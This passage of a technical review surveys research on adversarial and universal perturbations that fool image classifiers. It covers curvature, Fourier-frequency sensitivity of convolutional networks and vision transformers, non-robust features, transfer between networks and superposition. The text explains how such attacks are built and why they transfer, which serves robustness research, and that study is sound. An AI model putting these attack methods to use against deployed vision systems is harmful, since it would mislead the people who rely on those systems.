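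Recent measurements confirm that the linear approximation soon becomes inaccurate as a perturbation grows. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied seven image encoders, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. For 1,000 ImageNet images, the researchers computed the Jacobian, used it to predict how the output would change, and recorded how large a perturbation could get before the prediction was off by more than 10% in size or direction.

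Perturbations here are measured in gray levels, the 256 steps of brightness that an ordinary image file can store. In random directions, the median limit of the linear predictions ranged from 0.05 gray levels for one encoder to 0.31 for another. In the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive, according to its Jacobian, at least 90% of images reached the limit below 0.1 gray levels. A universal perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 changes a typical pixel value by about 5 gray levels, far beyond the range where the linear predictions hold.

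That counts against the flat account, at least as an exact description, but it doesn't establish the curved one. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured encoder outputs one image at a time and did not examine decision boundaries or directions that images share. An approximation based on the curvature at a single point could also fail at this distance. The success of the random vectors from the curved subspace is therefore more informative than the theorem that suggested them.

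Dohmatob and colleagues also object that the curvature condition is hard to verify in practice, because it refers to the nearest boundary point of an arbitrary image. Their own theory needs only the scores and gradients, which anyone with access to the model can measure, and it explains how singular values relate to the fooling rate. Suppose the gradients are all scaled to length one, and $k$ directions contain 90% of their average squared length. Then at most about 13% of the gradients can have less than half of their length in those directions, so an attacker restricted to them keeps at least half of the gradient's effect for most inputs. However, the results for neural networks cover only those whose weights stay close to their random starting values or, in one case, those in which only the final layer is trained.

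### Few directions for one image, and shared directions for many

A low-dimensional subspace is easy to find for a single image. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, give a short derivation. If the scores change linearly near an image, the shortest way to make label $k$ overtake the correct label $y$ is

$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

where $m$ is now the lead of the correct label and $w$ is the gradient of $k$'s score minus the gradient of $y$'s. With $C$ labels there are only $C$ gradients, so the shortest perturbation for that image always lies in a subspace of at most $C$ dimensions. For ImageNet this means at most 1,000 dimensions out of about 150,000.

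The derivation applies to any classifier with smooth scores, including one whose gradients at different images have nothing in common. Each image could have its own 1,000-dimensional subspace, and together these subspaces could fill the whole space. Universal perturbations require the subspaces of different images to overlap, and the number of labels doesn't guarantee that they do.

Liu and colleagues also report that perturbations of 1,000 images had a low rank in three kinds of network, including a vision transformer. They treated each colour channel of a picture as a matrix and looked at how the perturbation changed its singular values. On ImageNet, about 70% of these values barely changed. Low rank here means that the pattern within one picture is simple, like the scanned picture with three kinds of column, and not that there are few directions across pictures.

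Another experiment, in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), tested whether a subspace derived from the network's structure at one input contains what fools the network. Most of the perturbations' effect came from that subspace. Removing it from the perturbations cut their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.42%.

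### Class scores that respond alike

Jetley and colleagues started from the averaged Hessian but examined how each curved direction affects each label. For a classifier with ten labels, they considered ten boundaries, each separating one label from all the others, rather than the 45 boundaries between pairs of labels.

For the label "frog", the procedure works as follows:

1. Take the images that the network does not classify as frogs.
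2. Move each one the shortest way to the boundary with "frog".
3. At that point, compute the Hessian of the frog score minus the score of the image's original label.
4. Average the Hessians over all the images.
5. Extract the directions of the averaged table and sort them by curvature, from most positive to most negative.

Based on the geometry, moving an image far enough along a positively curved direction should change its label to "frog", moving a frog image along a negatively curved direction should change its label to something else, and moving an image along a flat direction should leave its label unchanged. All three predictions held in the convolutional networks tested. In Network in Network, for example, adding faint diamond-shaped striping to an image of a deer changed its label to "frog".

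They then plotted the frog score against the amount of the pattern added, with one curve for each image. The curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. This means that the score is approximately a sum,

$$F_{\text{frog}}(\text{image}) \approx G(s) + H(\text{rest}),$$

where $s$ is how much of the pattern the image contains and "rest" is everything at right angles to it. The contribution $G(s)$ is the same whether the rest of the image shows a deer or a truck, which is why a single pattern works on both.

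The curves were also roughly symmetric, so subtracting the pattern had about the same effect as adding it. Suppose a pattern adds $0.02s^2$ to the frog score. With $s=20$ or $s=-20$ it adds 8, so the classifier now labels as a frog every image whose frog score was less than 8 below the highest score. In the linear example, reversing the sign reversed the effect.

Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry comes from the variety of natural images. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky have opposite contrast but the same label, so a useful feature has to ignore the sign of the contrast. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that always have the same contrast, don't need to learn this and may lack the symmetry.

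This may also explain the dominant labels of 2016, when one perturbation sent most images to a few labels although the algorithm had no target. If the most effective directions each raise the score of a particular label, an algorithm that only looks for changes of label will push images toward a few labels. This is compatible with the earlier suggestion that dominant labels occupy large regions. It also fits the result for LeNet. With ten equally common labels, a vector that made the network label every image "frog" would have a fooling rate of 90%, not far above the 85% that random vectors from the curved subspace reached.

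### Classifying images with most directions removed

If the network relies on the curved directions to recognize objects, it should still recognize objects in images that contain only those directions. Jetley and colleagues tested this by projecting images onto subspaces, which keeps only the part of each image that lies in the subspace. They kept the most positively curved directions for each label, the most negatively curved, both together, or the flattest, and measured accuracy as they increased the number of directions.

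In many cases, the network could make most of its decisions using a relatively small number of strongly curved directions. It did much worse with the same number of flat directions, and the sign of the curvature hardly mattered. When the subspace contained only the most curved directions, accuracy on new images closely followed accuracy on the training images, so what the networks had learned there generalized. The two accuracies diverged only over less sensitive directions.

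The researchers then measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay in the same subspaces. Both input-specific and universal perturbations had a large share of their length in the directions that supported classification, as did saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a score.

In a variant of the test that connects directly to the 2016 normals, Jetley and colleagues calculated the singular vectors of the smallest perturbations for many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used such vectors to make perturbations, but had not checked whether the network could classify images with them. When Jetley and colleagues projected images onto the leading singular vectors, accuracy rose in much the same way as with the most curved directions. The last singular vectors, like the flat directions, contributed little to accuracy.

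The block of untrained inputs in the linear example would fail this test. Natural images contain nothing in that block, so keeping only that part of an image would leave a blank picture. The projection experiments therefore show that networks can classify images using the subspace in which they are vulnerable, which we could not infer from a high fooling rate.

These results don't quite show that the network relies on the directions that fool it because of what it has learned. Natural images have most of their contrast in relatively few directions, and the sensitive subspaces contained much of that contrast. Small perturbations were enough to fool the network within subspaces where the projected images had large norms. The network may therefore have classified images poorly from the flat directions partly because projecting onto them left little of the picture. Comparing subspaces that preserve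 equal amounts of the picture but differ in sensitivity could separate the two explanations.

The result applies to subspaces as a whole, not to each direction in them. A subspace that supports accurate classification can contain some directions that the network is sensitive to but that aren't necessary for that accuracy.

### The downsampling test

If attacks and classification depend on the same directions, deleting some of those directions should weaken both. Jetley and colleagues deleted fine detail by shrinking each image and enlarging it back to 227 pixels a side. They tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network closely related to CaffeNet, on 2,000 ImageNet images.

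For each image, they computed the smallest perturbation that fooled AlexNet without the shrinking step, then passed the perturbed image through that step. They repeated the test with the perturbations multiplied by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images and fooling rates, both in percent, and the average Euclidean norm of the original perturbations after resizing.

| Shrunk to (pixels a side) | Accuracy | Perturbation norm | Fooling rate ×1 | ×2 | ×3 | ×4 | ×5 | ×10 |
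|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75 | 63.96 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 55.80 | 53.19 | 32.75 | 77.25 | 88.95 | 92.20 | 94.35 | 97.65 |
| 150 | 53.50 | 46.86 | 35.55 | 58.35 | 77.90 | 85.95 | 89.25 | 95.65 |
| 120 | 51.75 | 41.92 | 36.15 | 49.80 | 66.20 | 76.90 | 82.95 | 92.90 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 37.98 | 41.65 | 49.25 | 59.95 | 68.05 | 74.80 | 88.30 |

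Shrinking the images to 100 pixels reduces the fooling rate from 100% to 41.65%, though accuracy also falls, from 57.75% to 48.10%. Enlarging the perturbation tenfold removes most of this protection, raising the fooling rate to 88.30%. The enlarged perturbation's norm after resizing is still only about 380, or 1.5% of the norm of a typical image. Random noise with a norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, so the larger norm alone doesn't explain the recovery.

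The first drop is so large mainly because the smallest perturbation that changes a label stops just beyond the boundary, so shortening it or turning it slightly brings the image back across. At 200 pixels, the perturbations kept 83% of their length, but two-thirds of them no longer changed the label. Doubling their length raised the fooling rate from 32.75% to 77.25%.

Without enlargement, the fooling rate rises again between 200 and 100 pixels, although the perturbations get weaker. Blurring may change some labels by itself, so part of the 41.65% may not be due to the perturbation.

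Jetley and colleagues also computed new perturbations from downsampled versions of the old ones. They searched only among the directions that remain after downsampling and found smaller perturbations that fooled the network. They conclude that discarding vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy and that the network stays just as vulnerable along the directions it still uses.

The table supports both conclusions, but it also indicates that the directions that fool the network overlap heavily, though not perfectly, with those it uses. At 200 pixels, the perturbations lost about 31% of their squared length and the network lost only 2 points of accuracy. At 100 pixels, they lost about 65%, and accuracy fell by a sixth. By this rough measure, much of each perturbation lay in fine detail that AlexNet responded to but seldom needed, so the network doesn't use all the directions that fool it equally.

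The overlap also does not mean that the network uses the directions as a person would. The diamond striping, for example, has no obvious connection with frogs. Nor does the overlap show whether such patterns predict the label, as the idea of non-robust features implies. Testing that requires training networks on the patterns.

### Why convolutional networks are sensitive to stripes

Part of the sharing may come from how a network is built. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, traced it to the way convolutional networks apply the same filter at every position. They described images in terms of Fourier basis functions, which are waves that look like stripes with a particular spacing and angle. Every image is a sum of these waves in different amounts, and finer stripes have higher frequencies.

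A row of pixels is enough to see why waves matter. Suppose a filter computes, at every position, twice the pixel's value minus the values of its two neighbours. Three inputs give the following results:

- The constant row 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0.
- The broad wave 1, 0, −1, 0 becomes 2, 0, −2, 0.
- The fine wave 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 4, −4, 4, −4.

The row wraps around, so the last pixel is next to the first. The filter multiplies each wave by 0, 2 or 4 without changing its shape. If a second layer applies the same filter, the factors become 0, 4 and 16. The two layers together are therefore most sensitive in the direction of the fine wave, whatever picture someone adds it to.

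Tsuzuku and Sato proved that the singular vectors of any stack of convolutional layers without nonlinear steps can all be single waves, with some mix of colours, if the image wraps around at its edges. The result still holds with normalization, which rescales a layer's output, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a layer moves its filter several pixels at a time, its singular vectors are combinations of a few waves instead.

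Real networks have nonlinear steps, so the researchers tested the prediction. They added one wave at a time to a batch of images and recorded the fooling rate for each frequency. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, some waves changed the predicted labels of at least 90% of the images in certain networks, even though no pixel value changed by more than 10. Changing a single pixel by its full range had almost no effect.

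They also chose one wave for four different ImageNet networks. With the same limit of 10, it changed 35–50% of labels, compared with 8–12% for random noise and 45–65% for the best of the perturbations published in 2016. Doubling its size raised the rate to 62–76%. To choose the wave, they needed only the labels the networks returned, not the weights. They also broke down the 2016 perturbations into waves and found that they were strong at low and middle frequencies, where the ImageNet networks were most sensitive.

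The waves are all at right angles to one another, and Tsuzuku and Sato counted hundreds that worked. These could still act through a smaller number of sensitive directions. When one frequency works, its neighbours tend to work too, because a filter only a few pixels wide can't respond strongly to one frequency without also responding to the next.

To check whether the design was responsible, the researchers used the same pictures to train multilayer perceptrons, which have a separate weight for every pixel and don't reuse filters across positions. In most cases these networks had no comparable sensitive frequencies. Since the training pictures were the same, this is evidence that reusing filters contributes to the weakness. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the filters, because the two kinds of network also differ in other ways.

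Convolution alone isn't enough to make a network easy to fool, either. A convolutional network called VGG was fooled on 95.8% of images from CIFAR-100, but on 0.0% of images of house numbers and 0.1% of handwritten digits. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that networks find the true signal more easily in the simple, standardized digits. They also attribute the lower sensitivity of two other networks to max-pooling, which their proofs don't cover. Max-pooling mixes the waves by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values.

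A network's design therefore seems to determine what kind of pattern is likely to fool it, while training determines which frequencies its filters amplify. This offers a simple explanation for why some perturbations transfer between models. Two convolutional networks can be vulnerable to the same stripes because both process waves separately and have learned filters that amplify similar frequencies, even if they share no more specific feature. The diamond striping that made a network classify deer as frogs is also a regular pattern, so the network's design may also shape the directions that help it recognize a class.

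### Vision transformers

Vision transformers are a useful test because they are built differently from convolutional networks, although they also reuse weights. Their first step applies the same weights to every patch, which is equivalent to a convolution that moves a whole patch at a time.

Tsuzuku and Sato's result for filters that move several pixels at a time also applies to the step where a transformer divides the picture into patches, but there it only loosely limits the singular vectors. If the filter moves 2 pixels at a time, each singular vector combines at most 4 waves. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it can combine up to 256, including both broad and fine stripes. The later layers also compare patches with one another in ways that depend on the picture. The theory therefore gives no strong reason to expect a transformer's most sensitive direction to be a single wave.

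Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared the frequencies at which convolutional networks and vision transformers are vulnerable. They computed a separate perturbation for each image, removed the frequencies above a cutoff from both the original and the perturbed images, and compared accuracy on the two sets as they raised the cutoff. They used several attack methods and three datasets of small images.

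Convolutional networks classified perturbed and original images with nearly the same accuracy when only low frequencies were kept. The perturbations lowered accuracy through middle and high frequencies. Three vision transformers were already 10–20 percentage points less accurate on perturbed images at low frequencies, and most of their loss came from low and middle frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato had found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were relatively insensitive to high frequencies, so an architecture's sensitivity to particular frequencies is not fixed. It may depend on the images and on whether one perturbation has to work for all of them.

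Vision transformers and convolutional networks are both sensitive to middle frequencies, which could help explain why a perturbation computed for a vision transformer changed 38–62% of convolutional networks' labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They computed a separate perturbation for each image, so their results show which frequencies transformers are sensitive to, but not whether different images share the same directions.

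Models can also be sensitive to the same frequencies without sharing a weakness there. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports that vision transformers are vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations but respond to them in considerably different ways. They all rely heavily on middle and low frequencies for classification, so the paper's attack concentrates perturbations on those frequencies to improve transfer. If this is right, a perturbation is more likely to fool a second transformer when it disturbs something both models use to recognize objects than when it exploits a sensitivity peculiar to one.

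## Whether universal perturbations contain features of the target class

A network may label diamond striping "frog" because frog photographs contain faint traces of the pattern, or because of an accident in that network's weights. If frog photographs do contain the pattern, a second network should be able to learn to recognize frogs from the pattern alone, without ever seeing a correctly labelled frog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test with input-specific perturbations in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

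### Learning from wrongly labelled images

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0.$$

The feature is robust if this still holds after an attacker has applied the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ to each image:

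$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified images but can mislead the model when an attacker perturbs them. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 on images with label 1 and −0.5 on the others. If a perturbation can move it by at most 0.2, it still averages at least 0.3 in the right direction. If a perturbation can move it by 2, the attacker can push its average on images with label 1 down to −1.5, which points to the wrong label.

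The experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a new label at random.
3. Perturb the image slightly, so that the classifier gives it the new label.
4. Store the perturbed image with the new label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

To a person, nearly all the stored images look mislabelled. Their visible content is unrelated to the labels, so the new network can learn only from the perturbations. It still classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 87.9%. Networks trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

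A small perturbation can't make a cat look like a deer, but it might slightly strengthen some robust deer features, and a network could learn from those. To control for this, a second version of the experiment gave each category a fixed wrong label. If every cat picture is labeled "deer", a network that learns what cats look like will call clean cats deer, so learning the visible features lowers its accuracy. The new networks still classified 43.7% and 64.4% of clean images correctly.

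This could also explain why perturbations transfer between models, since two networks trained for the same task are likely to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-label images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations.

### How far the explanation reaches

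Not all perturbations contain such features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then computed perturbations that fooled one network without changing the answers of others trained the same way from different random starts. Networks trained on images with these perturbations scored 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively, about the same as guessing.

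The perturbations that didn't transfer were also fragile. Random cropping, flipping, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label in 86% of cases, whereas ordinary perturbations kept their target label 95% of the time under the same changes. Fragile perturbations were rarer when the size limit was higher. When pixels could change by up to 3 gray levels, about 40% of successful perturbations had little effect on the other networks, but at 8 gray levels only 0.2% did.

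The original result also holds for medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), networks trained only on perturbed and relabelled images scored 59% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 82% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%). When the test images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, their accuracy was only slightly above chance on four of the five datasets.

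Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute whether these patterns deserve the name "features". They made images that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, and trained networks on them in four ways, one with labels and three without (for example, by filling in hidden parts of an image). On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods kept only 31% of the accuracy it achieved with natural images, compared with 79% for images made from robust features. Perturbations transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

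Part of this dispute is over the definition of "feature", because Ilyas and colleagues require only that a feature predict the label. But the evidence does narrow their explanation of transfer, because networks share non-robust features mainly when they have learned in the same way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival account, in which networks are vulnerable because their internal features overlap.

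### Scores that follow the perturbation

All of these experiments used a separate perturbation for each image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, studied universal ones, and measured how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to a network's output. They gave the network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and each time recorded the scores for all 1,000 labels, known as logits. They then compared the lists of scores by their Pearson correlation,

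$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y},$$

which is the covariance of two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

To check the measure, they added pairs of ordinary photographs. In one example, the network's scores for the sum correlated at 0.88 with its scores for a photograph of a rabbit and at 0.19 with its scores for the other photograph, and it labelled the sum "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 random pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs in 445 cases. In 96% of these, that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

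The researchers then computed a universal perturbation that made VGG19 label images "sea lion". The scores for a perturbed photograph correlated strongly with the scores for the perturbation alone, and hardly at all with those for the photograph alone. An untargeted universal perturbation showed the same pattern less strongly. When the researchers added moderate random noise instead, the scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean photograph. They conclude that universal perturbations are features and that images "behave like noise to them".

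Input-specific perturbations gave the opposite result. The scores depended more on the photograph than on the perturbation, although the network still misclassified the image. The network responded to the perturbation alone much as it would to noise, and the perturbation apparently formed features of the target class only when combined with its image.

A universal perturbation made VGG19 label about 72% of test images "sea lion", so it must affect the top score more than most images do. The other 999 scores also follow the perturbation, which is more informative because the attack could have succeeded without this.

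If images act only as noise to a universal perturbation, the choice of images used to compute it shouldn't matter. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tried three collections of photographs that the networks hadn't been trained on. The resulting perturbations made GoogLeNet assign the target label to 58.9–60.0% of test images, averaged over eight target classes, compared with 59.9% with ImageNet images. White images and random noise worked less well. The choice of photographs therefore hardly matters, but the algorithm needs something like photographs, so calling them noise is a slight overstatement.

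Newer measurements inside networks agree with the main finding. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) reports the entropy of each layer, which is high when many neurons are about equally active and low when a few dominate. In early layers, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In deep layers, perturbed images had much lower entropy than clean ones, close to that of the perturbation alone. Results were similar in seven networks, but the perturbations were made with the 2020 method, so this is not a fully independent check. Entropy also doesn't show which features dominate, because it is a single number per layer.

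### Recognizable patterns that teach little

We can't tell from one network's strong response whether the perturbation contains anything associated with real sea lions. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) applied the test of Ilyas and colleagues to universal perturbations. They sorted ImageNet photographs into ten broad categories, such as birds, cars and fungi, and mostly used a ResNet-18. They computed universal and input-specific perturbations with the same algorithm and size limit, and gave every perturbation a target category.

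When the universal perturbations were magnified, people could make out birds, the heads of cats and dogs, and the outlines of cars, whereas input-specific perturbations looked like noise. To see whether the network reacted to the same parts that people recognized, the researchers cut 64 random patches out of a perturbation and tested each one separately. The patches that most often produced the target label were also the most recognizable.

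Universal perturbations also worked on many images after being shifted, whereas input-specific ones shifted by more than eight pixels produced the target label no more often than chance. Park and colleagues explain that a universal perturbation works on a photograph whether or not the photograph has been shifted. Shifting the photograph one way is nearly the same as shifting the perturbation the other way, provided the network's output depends little on where things are in the image.

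New networks learned much less about the target class from universal perturbations than from input-specific ones, even though a universal perturbation can contain a recognizable, movable bird's head and input-specific ones look like noise. Networks trained on images with universal perturbations classified at most 23.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 74.5% for input-specific perturbations and 10% for guessing. The gap was similar under a per-pixel limit (26.5% against 78.7%) and on CIFAR-10 (23.3% against 64.3%).

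Park and colleagues also varied the number of images that each perturbation had to work on:

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

Accuracy falls sharply between 8 and 16 images, so most of the useful signal is gone before the patterns in the perturbation become clearly recognizable to people, at about 64 images.

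The limit on size doesn't seem to explain the loss. A perturbation that had to divide its strength between two images should give about the same accuracy as an input-specific perturbation of half the size, but halving the size of input-specific perturbations left accuracy at 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for pairs. The variety of the images doesn't explain it either. When each perturbation had to work only on images from one of the ten categories, accuracy was 23.9%, and for a single kind of animal or object, such as terriers, it was 27.1%.

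### Repeated perturbations and leakage

The comparison could be unfair in two ways, and Park and colleagues examine both in their appendices. First, computing a universal perturbation for every training image would take too long, so they used the same one for a whole batch of images. A network could then memorize that a fixed pattern goes with the label "bird" without learning anything about birds. They tried larger numbers of distinct perturbations and report that accuracy rose only marginally, though they give no figures. Second, the universal set was smaller because they left out images on which the perturbation failed, so they reduced the number of input-specific examples to match.

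More perturbations don't guarantee more variety, though. Universal perturbations for the same category looked alike, and when the researchers penalized similarity, the algorithm mostly rearranged the same motifs. Repetition may also partly explain the numbers in the table. If each group of images had its own perturbation, using 16 images per perturbation gave the training set a sixteenth as many perturbations as using one image per perturbation. The table doesn't show how much of the effect came from having fewer perturbations and how much from each one having to work on more images.

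The similar motifs also raise doubts about whether the five GoogLeNet perturbations from 2016 were as diverse as their small inner products suggested. Park and colleagues question whether inner products of pixels are the right measure of diversity. Moving a drawing of a bird's head across the image can reduce its inner product with the original to almost zero, although the network may respond to both versions in nearly the same way.

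The second possible problem is leakage from robust features. It is more serious here than in the original experiment because 23.2% accuracy is so close to chance that a slight leak might explain the whole difference. With fixed wrong labels, leaked features would lower accuracy, but it was still 19.1% under the per-pixel limit, compared with 26.5% for random labels. Some of the signal must therefore come from non-robust features.

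As another check, Park and colleagues froze networks that had already learned from correctly labelled images and trained only a final linear layer on the images with universal perturbations. Accuracy on clean images was 36.9% with the features of an ordinary network, 35.0% with those of a second network trained from a different random start, and 22.3% with those of a robust network, which had learned to classify perturbed images correctly. Even the lowest figure is well above 10%, so some leakage does occur.

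However, the robust network didn't respond to a universal perturbation from an ordinary network, even when the perturbation was enlarged. If the perturbation consisted mainly of weak robust features, enlarging it should have had an effect. Together, these checks make it likely that universal perturbations contain non-robust features of the target class. The amount is uncertain because leakage may account for part of the 13-point gap between 23.2% and chance.

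### What transfers to other networks

If a perturbation contains features that networks share, it should also work on other networks. Park and colleagues took perturbed images that had fooled one ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG16 and on another ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. For all ten target categories, these networks chose the target label more often for input-specific perturbations than for universal ones. If the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues is right, universal perturbations contain fewer shared non-robust features than input-specific ones do.

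This seems to contradict the experiments of 2016, in which universal perturbations transferred to every other network. But those experiments counted any change of label, and Park and colleagues counted only changes to the target. Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured both for "sea lion" perturbations on five networks:

| Computed for | Tested on | Wrong label (%) | "Sea lion" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
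| VGG19 | VGG19 | 92.5 | 75.6 |
| VGG19 | VGG16 | 83.4 | 44.5 |
| VGG16 | VGG19 | 83.0 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-152 | VGG16 | 55.1 | 1.6 |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 54.8 | 0.01 |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | 34.9 | 0.3 |

Apart from the two VGG networks, no network labelled more than 1.7% of images "sea lion" when the perturbation came from another network. The perturbation still caused errors, but Zhang, Benz and colleagues measure the share of images that the network gets wrong, which includes some it would have got wrong without the perturbation. The versions of GoogLeNet and VGG19 that Sun and colleagues tested were wrong on about 30% of clean images.

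A pattern that pushes one network's predictions toward "sea lion" usually pushes another's toward a different class, or toward no particular class. So when an untargeted perturbation transfers, we can't conclude that the two networks share a feature of any class. The perturbation may instead disturb something both networks rely on, such as the edge detectors that Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest.

### How both results can be right

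The 2020 study measured how strongly a perturbation influences a network already trained on a set of categories, while the 2021 study measured how much a new network can learn about those categories from perturbations alone. A perturbation can strongly influence the trained network even if a new network would learn little from it.

Suppose a network recognizes birds by 100 faint cues, and each photograph of a bird contains a different 30 of them. A universal perturbation strengthens the same 4 cues in every image, because only those work on any background. An input-specific perturbation strengthens the 25 cues that work best on its image. Both make the trained network classify the image as a bird.

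A new network trained on the universal perturbation will learn only 4 cues. The average photograph of a bird contains 1.2 of them, and about a quarter contain none, so the network will often fail. Thousands of input-specific perturbations would cover all 100 cues, and a network trained on them would detect 30 in every clean photograph. Any one of these perturbations might look like noise, because its cues depend on the image it was made for.

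The experiment with frozen networks fits this account. The final layer reached 36.9% on features from an ordinary network, while a network trained from scratch on the same images reached 26.5%. The perturbed images must therefore contain more information about the categories than a new network extracts. But the frozen networks had already learned from correct labels which cues belong together, so this is not direct evidence that universal perturbations use only a few cues.

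The account also predicts that models should learn more from more varied perturbations, but Park and colleagues report that increasing visual variety had little effect on accuracy. Their attempts at variety often produced the same motifs in new places, so the prediction hasn't had a demanding test. They did get clearly different patterns when they targeted individual kinds of bird, such as ostriches, using a network trained on finer labels.

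Photographs that fool a network without any perturbation suggest why so few cues might work on every image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,140 ImageNet photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified and a robust one classified correctly. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer for 31.8% of them, so the detail had been misleading it. But transplanting that detail onto other photographs transferred the wrong label only 0.17% of the time. In this respect the misleading detail resembles an input-specific perturbation, which works only on the image it was made for.

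The comparison has a weakness, because the photographs probably lay close to a decision boundary. Trimming just 2% off the edges removed about a third of them from the group. A cue that changes the label of a borderline image may be too weak to change the label of an image that the network classifies with confidence, even if the cue doesn't depend on its surroundings.

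## Overlapping features as a cause of shared weaknesses

Non-robust features are patterns in photographs, and their existence doesn't explain how a network stores them or why strengthening one should disturb a score that depends on another. Interpretability researchers have proposed superposition as an explanation. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so an attacker who activates the right combination of features can make the network detect a feature that is absent. If several networks arrange their features the same way, the same combination should mislead all of them.

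### More features than dimensions

Suppose the activations $h$ of a layer are a sum of feature directions $v_i$ of length one, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature. A later layer can read feature $j$ by taking the inner product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the interference is zero, but a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ such directions.

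Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. When each of five features was absent 90% of the time, a network with two dimensions arranged the feature directions as a pentagon. Each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network can subtract 0.31 from each and replace negative values with zero, which leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest.

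This filter fails when both neighbours of feature 1 are active and feature 1 is not. Feature 1 then has a readout of 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the subtraction. If the features occur independently, both neighbours are active together in only 1% of inputs, so the error has little effect on the network's average performance. But an attacker can produce this combination whenever it is useful.

An attacker can also spread a small change over all five features in proportion to their overlaps with feature 1, which are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Their squares add up to 2.5, so a change with a Euclidean norm of 0.1 moves the readout by 0.1 × √2.5, or about 0.16. If the directions were at right angles, it could move the readout by at most 0.1. In general, if $M$ directions are spread evenly through $d$ dimensions, the squares add up to $M/d$, and the attacker can move the readout $\sqrt{M/d}$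 times as far as with directions at right angles. The small changes add up as in the linear example, except that the weights come from overlaps between features.

Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks, where other explanations for vulnerability exist. But they suggested that perturbations might transfer between models if correlations among features largely determine how networks arrange those features.

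### An attack that follows from the overlaps

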